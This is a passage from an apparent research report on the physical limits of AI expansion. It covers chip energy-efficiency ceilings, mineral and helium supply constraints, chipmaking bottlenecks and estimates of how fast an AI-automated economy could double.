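Starting from the B200's 8-bit efficiency instead would add 0.3 orders of magnitude. The number of erasures per operation matters much more.

| Erasures per operation | Operations per joule | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 |
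| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 |

Ten erasures is very optimistic for an ordinary circuit, which overwrites a gate's old output whenever that output changes. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers needs at least 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. An 8-bit multiplier is about four times as large, so about 120 would switch. Counting each switch as one erasure lowers the ceiling by a factor of 12.

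Random thermal motion would often flip a bit stored with only the minimum energy, so Ho and colleagues assume that a practical transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much to be reliable. If the chip dissipates that energy each time a transistor switches, the possible improvement over today's efficiency falls from 5.4 orders of magnitude to between 3.4 and 4.4.

Refrigerating the chips doesn't help. Erasing a bit at 30 kelvin takes a tenth as much energy as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use nine joules to move each joule of heat back up to room temperature, which cancels the whole saving.

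### The limits of today's transistors

Nearly all existing processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the energy that goes into transistors and the energy that goes into wires:

**energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²**

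Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose a range from barely achievable to fairly conservative. The last column of the table gives the geometric midpoint of each range.

| Quantity, for a 4-bit operation | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre (farads) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
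| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

At the midpoints of their ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because a high value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total energy per operation large.

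Lowering the voltage saves the most energy in wires, since halving it cuts their energy use to a quarter. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Transistors can in theory still switch at 0.036 volts, but their on and off states then differ so little that correcting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Capacitance looks harder to reduce, as it stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022.

Ho and colleagues divided their result by 16 to compare it with the H100, because a simple circuit needs about 16 times the energy to multiply numbers with four times as many bits. This left room for a 207-fold improvement. They estimated a 50% chance that progress stops before that point. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

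The B200 has since narrowed the gap to about 130-fold at 16 bits. But real chips don't follow the rule of 16, and the B200 is only four times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16. At 4 bits, it is therefore about 520-fold below the ceiling, so there is still room for between two and three orders of magnitude of improvement.

Later developments support the choice of 4-bit arithmetic. It was mostly a research prospect in 2023, but Nvidia has built it into its chips since 2024. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4 changed its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by only about 1%. Which 4-bit format is used matters more in training, where one format needed 36% more text than another to reach the same result.

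The estimate is generous in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and not data transfers to and from main memory. But it also excludes several technologies that might do better, including optical connections, carbon nanotubes and circuits that calculate inside the memory. It is an upper limit for one way of making computers, and engineers could switch to another if a better one became practical.

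A 130-fold improvement is about seven doublings. At the pace of improvement from the V100 to the B200, chips would reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s. At the faster rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, they would reach it in the mid-2030s. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, an earlier forecast of peak speed, predicted that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors could shrink no further. AI systems that took over chip design might shorten any of these timelines.

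Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices. If chips became far cheaper, electricity would make up most of the cost, and the efficiency ceiling would limit how cheap computing could get.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that erased nothing could use less energy per operation than the limit. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, it could output the first input and a bit that shows whether the two inputs differ.

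Keeping every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. A reversible computer therefore calculates an answer, copies it, and runs the calculation backwards to return its working memory to the starting state. This takes more steps and more circuitry than erasing the intermediate results.

The hardware also has to recover the energy stored in its transistors and wires, by charging them gradually and passing the charge back and forth through a resonator, an electrical counterpart of a pendulum. Charging more slowly wastes less energy. In an example from the website FirstPrinciples, a chip that runs at half the speed uses a quarter of the power, so two such chips do the work of one fast chip using half the energy.

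At present prices, replacing one $30,000 chip with two slower ones at $30,000 each would save $1,500 of electricity over five years but cost another $30,000. The replacement would make much more sense if chips were plentiful and the power supply were fixed, as under a heat limit. But slowing chips down can't keep saving energy indefinitely, because transistors leak current for as long as an operation lasts.

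Vaire, a British start-up, has built the most prominent recent test chip. In May 2025, Fortune reported the company's claim that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified it (Kahn, 2025). Vaire's chip Ice River, tested that August, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. If these factors compare the energy used without and with recovery, the first matches the 30% saving and the second implies a saving of about 44%.

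Ice River is a long way from an AI chip. Vaire's engineers told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that its logic was "intentionally kept relatively simple and unoptimized". They used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind Nvidia's. In 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

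Hopes for reversible computing far exceed the results. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) reports that Michael Frank, who worked on Ice River, had earlier estimated at Sandia National Laboratories that the approach might improve efficiency up to 4,000-fold. A 30% saving equals about a year and a half of ordinary progress in chips. Reversible computing has passed a first test of principle but gives little reason yet to raise the practical ceiling.

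### Is the brain already near the limit?

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that it is already close to the practical limits on energy efficiency. If so, computers that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left to improve, and an AI takeoff would be slower. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses this argument against an intelligence explosion that lasts only hours or days.

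Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that this misapplies Landauer's result. A synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, performs something like an analog multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping one bit. And the brain, like a chip, spends most of its energy moving signals.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the online writer DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's physics. Among other things, Cannell's critics dispute his claim that reliably erasing a bit takes many times the theoretical minimum energy, perhaps 50 times. Ho and colleagues assume a similar multiple, but only for circuits that discard the energy they store. Cannell's claim is therefore less well supported as a physical limit than as a description of conventional chips.

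His conclusion about takeoff depends on more than the efficiency of neurons. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* suggests that algorithms as capable as the brain's could be developed on much less efficient hardware. Improving those algorithms could then make AI more capable without increasing operations per joule. The brain also had to fit through a birth canal and run on food, so a design nearly ideal under those conditions could be far from ideal for a data centre.

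AIs could also be numerous without matching the brain's efficiency. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a contest to test Cannell's argument, a participant points out that 5 terawatts would run only 250 million human-level AIs if each needed 20 kilowatts. That is many times the number of professional scientists in the world. If computers matched the brain's 20 watts, the same power would run 250 billion of them, about 30 for every living person.

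### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, who researches how to run AI models efficiently, thinks the practical limits are much closer. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), his argument against artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything humans can), starts from the premise that computation is physical. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help memory less because data must still travel to where the chip uses it. Dettmers says a designer could easily build a chip that performs 10 quintillion operations per second, but the memory could not supply data fast enough.

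Dettmers says that chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as Tensor Cores, faster memory and shorter numbers. Now that chips use 4-bit arithmetic, he thinks no such features are left to add. Numbers can't get much shorter, since a 2-bit number can take only four values. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

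The chip ratings contradict the strongest version of this claim. Both the V100 and the B200 have Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, and comparing them at 16 bits excludes any gain from shorter numbers. Operations per joule still rose 5.4-fold from the V100 to the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year across Nvidia's data-centre chips. But their trend begins long before 2018, so it can't show whether progress slowed after that.

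Dettmers's argument about memory is stronger. Among the best chips of each year, arithmetic speed grew 30% a year faster than the rate at which memory could supply data. Chip designers can keep raising the advertised number of operations per second while many programs speed up much less.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level AI software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that existing chips leave most of their computing capacity unused. According to Together AI's summary of his case, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they do not yet show what the newest chips can do.

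Software improvements since then had raised the output of B200 chips about 1.7-fold by 5 June 2026, from roughly 300,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000, with the same chips and power allowance. The Context reports these figures from measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

The headroom Fu describes is also limited, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Going from 20% to 100% utilization would be a fivefold gain, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Some training runs have less room to improve. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* calculates 37% utilization for one of the models Fu cites, which leaves a gain of at most 2.7-fold. A busy chip also draws more power than an idle one, so the gain per joule would be smaller than the gain in speed.

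In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers again stressed the time and energy needed to move data, and Fu stressed the unused capacity of chips. These points largely overlap, because chips are often idle while they wait for data from memory. Better software can shorten the wait by reusing data and fetching it earlier, but moving data will still take some time and energy.

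Even if Dettmers were right that operations per joule had stopped rising, AI could still grow by using more joules. He compares AI with the human brain, which he says cannot get bigger because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support two bigger ones. That is a limit on energy supply, and data centres can draw on power stations. The heat limit of one watt per square metre would still let AI's power use rise more than 2,000-fold. Dettmers answers that steady progress takes exponentially more resources, so his case depends on how much ability the extra computing adds.

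## Which materials would run short?

Within the limits set by sunlight and heat, AI could use thousands of times more power than it does now, but only if people can build enough solar panels, cables and computers, all of which need metals and minerals.

Miners rarely empty a mine completely. They start with the ore that is cheapest to extract, then move on to ore that is poorer, deeper or farther from a port. Each tonne of metal takes more energy and machinery than the last, and the price rises until buyers use less of the metal or switch to another. So how much a metal limits production depends on how quickly its cost rises and how easily something else can replace it.

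### Ore grades and the mineralogical barrier

An ore's grade is the share of the mined rock that is the wanted metal. At 0.5%, a typical grade for copper today, miners have to dig up and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. At 0.25% they need 400 tonnes. This gives a rule of thumb for the energy and equipment that mining takes:

**mining cost per tonne of metal ∝ 1 / ore grade**

The rule applies to mining and milling, which turn rock into a concentrate of standard richness, about 30% copper. Smelting the concentrate takes the same energy whichever ore it came from, so energy use over the whole process rises more slowly as the ore grade falls. Fizaine and Court found in 2015 that halving the grade raised this total energy use by about half across 34 metals. Energy use in mining and milling alone can rise faster than the rule implies, because miners have to grind poor ore more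 finely to free the metal.

At very low grades the rule no longer holds. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc, tin and gold occur either as distinct mineral grains or as single atoms inside the crystals of common rock, with little in between. Miners can separate the grains from crushed rock with relatively little energy. To extract the single atoms, they would have to destroy the crystals chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. This jump is called Skinner's mineralogical barrier, and for copper it probably lies at a grade of around 0.1%.

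Iron, aluminium and silicon have no such barrier. They are so common that their grades decline gradually from rich ore to ordinary rock.

### How much copper could a larger economy get?

Copper is the metal to worry about most, because electrical equipment depends on it and its ores are already poor. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In Chile, they fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while energy use at copper mines rose 46%, though higher output may explain part of the increase.

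Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. If people kept using copper in the same way, doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take another 800 million tonnes.

| Size of the economy | New copper needed (million tonnes) | Ore grade reached | Mining capital per tonne (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 1.35 |
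| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

These increases are modest for the economy as a whole. Mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply-chain cost of buildings and machines, so making them would cost about 9% more even if all mining became 3.3 times as expensive.

However, the estimate for a tenfold larger economy is uncertain. Such estimates come from curves of how much copper lies at each grade, and one that Gerst built in 2008 covers less than 1.8 billion tonnes. Conventional processing also works only down to a grade of about 0.2%; 0.15% is below that limit and close to the barrier. An economy that large would probably have to use less copper per machine.

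Aluminium is the main substitute for copper. It conducts 61% as well as copper of the same thickness but has only a third of the density, so an aluminium wire with 1.6 times the cross-section can carry the same current at half the weight. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which is usually acceptable.

Switching to aluminium wouldn't take much more energy. Producing a kilogram of copper takes about 37 megajoules and a kilogram of aluminium about 76, but half a kilogram of aluminium can replace a kilogram of copper. If copper took 100 times as much energy to produce, hardly anyone would use it for power cables. Skinner's barrier therefore limits copper use much more than it limits electricity transmission.

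Aluminium makes up about 8% of Earth's crust, and its supply depends mainly on electricity, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours. Iron would not run short either. Its ores contain 30–65% iron, so the poorest ore in use has about half the iron content of the richest. Even increasing extraction tenfold would multiply the mining capital needed per tonne by 1.4 at most.

### Materials for a planet of solar panels

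Estimates of how much metal is left measure either reserves or resources. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably at current prices with current technology. Resources also include deposits that might become worth mining later, and sometimes deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. Reserves can therefore grow when prices rise or companies drill more.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes yearly figures for each mineral. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, gives reserves of 980 million tonnes, which is 43 years of mining at the 2025 rate. As of 2015, identified resources contained 1.5 billion tonnes of unextracted copper, and undiscovered resources an estimated 3.5 billion more. (The figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for identified resources includes 600 million that miners had already extracted.)

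A solar power system designed to use as little material as possible would have panels made of thin plastic films stapled to the ground. The films would contain two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, with each layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries would store power for the night. Every part would be designed to last one year instead of the usual 25. Nobody has built such a system at scale, and present solar farms use more material per watt.

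The table shows how much of each element the system would need, in millions of tonnes. The smallest version supplies slightly less than the world's current energy use of 20 terawatts, and the largest covers all land.

| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | 6,000 terawatts | Reserves | Resources | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | no estimate | 60 terawatts |
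| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 90,000 or more | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | no estimate | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 350 or more | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 terawatts |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 2,000 or more | 1,600 terawatts |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 260,000 or more | 3,200 terawatts |

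Caesium and iodine would run short first, at about three times present energy use. Neither shortage looks decisive. Seawater contains vast amounts of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Only the solar panels' perovskite layers need caesium, and designs without it should be possible. Manufacturers could also go back to silicon panels, which take much more energy to make.

Nickel would run short before copper. Resources of 350 million tonnes would run out at about 1,350 terawatts. Mineral lumps on one part of the Pacific seabed may hold another 270 million tonnes, but nobody had mined them commercially as of 2025.

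Copper would run short before panels covered most of the land unless people also found and mined the undiscovered copper. The system needs about 0.88 million tonnes of copper per terawatt, which gives the following limits.

| Copper counted | Million tonnes | Enough for | Share of land covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 1,100 terawatts | 18% |
| Identified resources | 1,500 | 1,700 terawatts | 28% |
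| Identified and undiscovered resources | 5,000 | 5,700 terawatts | 95% |

Even the last row leaves no copper for anything that uses the electricity. Most of the system's copper is in the windings of voltage converters, and nearly all the rest is in cables. However, Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in both electrical equipment and power cable.

The short lifetime also means people would have to rebuild the whole system every year. If recyclers lost 5% of the copper each time, a system of 1,000 terawatts would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly twice what the world now mines. Longer-lasting cables and converters would reduce these losses but might take more material at the start.

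### What AI computers are made of

An AI chip contains very little metal. The heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all the metal depletion from Nvidia's A100 card, according to *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026). The processor and its memory account for most of the carbon emissions from making the card, because turning silicon into chips takes a lot of energy.

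*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, estimates how much hardware material ten training runs used up. It assigns each run a share of the material in its chips, assuming the chips last three years. The total came to 307 grams of copper, 10 of iron, 4.5 of tin, 3 of silicon and 2.5 of nickel. The copper weighed about a hundred times as much as the silicon, mainly because of the heat sinks.

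Researchers know less about the materials in the rest of an AI data centre. *Expert Assessment* (2025) says that data are limited, though existing studies estimate what standard servers are made of. Those estimates may be a poor guide to AI servers, which carry more chips and cooling equipment.

Copper could run short in data centres before it runs short in very light solar panels. If data centres contained 10 kilograms of copper per kilowatt, including wiring and cooling, copper reserves would be enough for 98 terawatts of data centres, about 4,000 times AI's power use in 2025. The 10-kilogram figure is invented, but it is over ten times what the minimal solar system needs. At 30 kilograms per kilowatt, the reserves would be enough for 33 terawatts, about 1,400 times AI's 2025 power use. These limits are similar to the heat limits. Using aluminium instead of copper for cables and heat sinks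 would raise the copper limits.

Old servers are also a fairly good source of metal. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) notes that their aluminium, steel and copper are in large parts such as cooling equipment and enclosures, and that recyclers can recover gold, silver, palladium and platinum from shredded circuit boards. But this recycling would offset at most 4% of the emissions from making the hardware, because it doesn't save the energy used to make chips.

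### The ingredients of chipmaking

Silicon is not scarce, because producers make it from quartzite, a common rock. Schnebele's *Silicon* (2026) lists aluminium alloys and chemicals as the main uses of silicon metal in the United States. Chipmakers need a much purer form, and the hard part is purifying the silicon and keeping it pure.

Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from high-purity quartz, which contains less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reports that only a few places have usable deposits and that most uses have no economic substitute. Two companies near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce all the American supply. Konvoy, a venture-capital firm, reports in its newsletter *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026) that the town supplies 70–90% of the quartz chipmakers need. Both companies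 closed before Hurricane Helene in September 2024, and floods then tore out over 30 miles of the region's only railway line. Konvoy describes the resulting scare about chip supplies as brief.

Other sources of quartz exist, but they are worse or more expensive. In April 2025 China announced over 35 million tonnes of reserves, about 350 times what American producers sold that year. Early tests of the Chinese quartz found 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with under 10 for quartz from Spruce Pine. Factories can also grow quartz crystals for about $200 a kilogram, roughly 17 times the price of the most expensive mined quartz, which costs about $12. That would be a serious expense for chipmakers, but chips are valuable enough that it probably wouldn't end production.

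For some other materials, the years of supply left are a poor indicator of how easily buyers can get them. The figures are not strictly comparable, because resources are a broader category than reserves.

| Material | Output in 2025 | Known supply | Years at that output | Largest producer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3,300 tonnes | 66,000 tonnes (reserves) | 20 | China, 12% |
| Copper | 23 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes (reserves) | 43 | Chile, 23% |
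| Helium | 190 million cubic metres | 40 billion cubic metres (resources) | 210 | United States, 43% |
| Gallium | 900 tonnes | over 1 million tonnes (in aluminium ore) | over 1,100 | China, 99% |

Electronics makers can probably get all the gold they need, even though it looks like the scarcest material. Electronics and other electrical manufacturers use only 7% of the gold consumed worldwide, according to Sheaffer's *Gold* (2026), while jewellery takes 40% and physical bars 24%. The average price rose 38% in 2025, but consumption in electronics did not change over the first nine months of the year. Manufacturers also keep redesigning products to use less gold, for example by putting a thin layer of it on a cheaper metal.

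Helium, which chip factories use, is a more serious concern. Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026) reports that large users in the United States seldom recycle it. About 17% of American helium goes to semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres. If the same share applied worldwide and that part of demand grew a hundredfold, identified resources would last about 12 years instead of 210. Chip factories could make helium last longer by recycling it, which is becoming more common. Chipmakers also use neon, krypton and xenon, but these come from the air, so their supply depends on separation plants rather than deposits.

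Helium can also run short before reserves are depleted, because its production is geographically concentrated. Qatar produced a third of the world's supply in 2025. On 2 March 2026, its Ras Laffan gas plant stopped producing liquefied natural gas and associated products, cutting its helium output by at least 14%, according to The Oregon Group, which publishes commentary on commodities. China, which imports about 85% of its helium, then reportedly faced significant shortages.

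### By-products and export controls

Supplies of gallium and germanium are harder to expand than supplies of copper because hardly anyone mines for these two metals directly. Producers recover most gallium while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and some coal. AI processors are made of silicon, but laser diodes and some circuits for high-performance computers use gallium, and the optical fibres that carry data use germanium.

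Bauxite contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, so the roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite that miners dig up each year contain about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, 25 times what producers extract. Ore that people already mine could therefore meet a large rise in demand, although no plant would recover all of the gallium.

China has nevertheless been able to restrict the supply, because it makes nearly all primary gallium. It imposed export controls in August 2023, banned exports to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026). Despite the ban, US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025 to 25 tonnes, at an average price about 30% higher than in 2024. These imports cost about $15 million in total, a tiny sum for the chip industry.

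Restrictions on germanium had a larger effect. Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) reports that Chinese exports of the metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same period of 2025. Its price in Europe rose 71% between January and October 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, although imports of germanium dioxide rose. Silicon or gallium arsenide can replace germanium in some electronics, but gallium arsenide depends on Chinese gallium.

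China restricts exports of 14 minerals to the United States, including antimony and tungsten, according to the USGS. Such controls could slow one country's AI industry for years without changing how much computing Earth's materials allow. New suppliers can enter the market, but they need processing plants as well as ore. For example, the United States has not recovered primary gallium since 1987, and in November 2025 its government awarded $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Former producers such as Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan have idle plants. Countries other than China, Japan and Russia could together make an estimated 100 tonnes of gallium a year, about five times what the United States uses.

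## How fast could chip factories and power plants multiply?

Earth has enough metal for far more AI hardware than anyone can build today. In late 2026, AI companies are short of grid connections, permits and manufactured goods such as chipmaking machines, memory and transformers. How fast the supply of AI hardware can grow therefore depends on how fast existing factories and power plants can produce more of both.

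### What is slowing the build-out

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 and said it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Customers wait more than a year for ASML's advanced machines, and some already want to order for 2029 and 2030.

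ASML plans to make about 85 machines of its main EUV model in 2027, 30% more than in 2026. It had planned 110 EUV machines for 2028 and may add about a dozen, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. ASML is also upgrading machines that chipmakers already own, and chipmakers can move capacity from phones to AI, so the supply of AI chips could temporarily grow faster. But the first phase of ASML's new campus won't open until 2029.

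Chipmakers then have to join each processor to its memory, which TSMC does with a process called CoWoS. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell packages, for example, holds two processors and eight stacks of memory. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026. Industry estimates put capacity at about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and TSMC's target for 2027 at 227,000, according to *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure and reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC still expects to roughly double its packaging capacity in a year, whereas ASML can't double its output of lithography machines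 that quickly.

Memory is scarce too. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Memory makers are trying to expand. ASML expects its sales to them to rise about 75% in 2026, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

The chips also need electricity. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast by the research firm Digitimes that companies will ship 26 million high-end AI processors in 2027. If each needed as much grid power as Nvidia's B200, about 2.2 kilowatts, running them all at once would take 56 gigawatts. The world's data centres drew about that much on average in 2025, and the IEA expects their demand to grow by about the same amount between 2025 and 2030. Some of the processors will need less power, but either Digitimes's forecast or the IEA's may well be wrong.

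Buyers wait years for gas turbines and large transformers. Permits can hold up a data centre even when the equipment is ready, and Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026.

A factory can build a large transformer in about three months. The rest of a buyer's wait is time in a queue, which manufacturers can shorten by building more factories. Today's lead times are therefore a poor guide to how fast production could grow in the long run. A better guide is how long a set of factories takes to reproduce itself.

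### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Economists call this rate the von Neumann growth rate.

In a simple model, an economy consists only of factories and power plants. Each factory needs one power plant to run, and in a year it can build either another factory or another power plant. An economy with 100 of each can therefore build 100 things a year. It grows fastest by building 50 factories and 50 power plants, because unpowered factories and spare power plants are useless. This gives a growth rate of 0.5 a year.

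In general, the growth rate of this economy is:

**growth rate = 1 / (factory-years to build a factory + factory-years to build a power plant)**

If growth is continuous, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate.

| Factory-years per factory | Factory-years per power plant | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
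| ½ | 3 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1½ | 0.40 | 1.7 |

If a power plant takes three factory-years to build, halving the work needed to build a factory hardly speeds up growth, but halving the work needed to build a power plant speeds it up a lot. If 5% of the factories and power plants wore out every year, the annual growth rate would fall by 5 percentage points.

A real economy has hundreds of industries, and the calculation becomes a matrix equation:

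**x = Ax + Dx + λBx**

Here **x** lists how much each industry produces. **A** records the goods each industry uses up, such as the steel in a car, and **D** records the equipment that wears out and must be replaced. **B** records the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The output left after **Ax** and **Dx** goes into new equipment, which lets every industry grow at the rate λ. Only one value of λ, the Von Neumann growth rate, allows every industry to have a positive size.

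### Doubling in about a year

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, solved this equation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work people do now, but that technology would otherwise stay the same.

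Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it. The left-hand estimate assumes factories run around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation, while the right-hand estimate assumes they never stop.

| What the estimate includes | Growth per year, with maintenance stops | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year, without stops | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
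| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 | 1.38 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 | 1.26 | 7 |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 0.70 | 12 | 1.20 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 14 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 | 0.57 | 15 |

If people consumed nothing, the economy would double every 9 to 14 months, or about every 18 months if factories kept their present hours. Other rich countries have similar Von Neumann rates.

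Replacing workers costs little in this model. A robot that cost $30,000 and did work worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of more than 100 workers, if matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. The brain figure is very uncertain, with plausible values spanning a factor of 10,000. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46.

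Poorer metal ores would slow growth even less. Binder estimates that they would take about 0.02 off the growth rate during the first few doublings. The rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.77 if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, and to 0.41 if extracting oil and gas did.

### Running out of oil

Oil differs from copper because people burn most of it. Producers have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, roughly half of what they can recover. Binder estimates that a third of the extracted oil went into building today's factories, roads and other capital, for example by powering construction machinery or making cement.

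| Size of the economy | Oil needed to build it (billion barrels) | Share of the remaining 1,500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 700–1,000 | 47–67% |
| 5 times | 2,500–3,500 | 167–233% |

An economy that doubled every 14 months would grow to about four times its present size in a little over two years, and that growth would use up most of the remaining oil.

Producers have extracted only 16% of recoverable natural gas. The rest would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal would last much longer. Companies already make some oil from coal and gas, though expanding this would take a lot of new equipment. Burning coal would badly damage the climate long before supplies ran out, so an economy that kept doubling would probably have to switch to solar or nuclear power.

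Switching away from fossil fuels would slow growth more than the main estimate suggests. Doubling the equipment needed for mining and drilling, as in the row for higher mining and fuel costs, lowers the growth rate to 0.70. In Binder's estimates, replacing all fossil fuels at costs projected for 2030 lowers the rate to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. If construction lags reduced these rates by the same proportion as before, the economy would double every 20 to 22 months. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage, which isn't enough to last the night.

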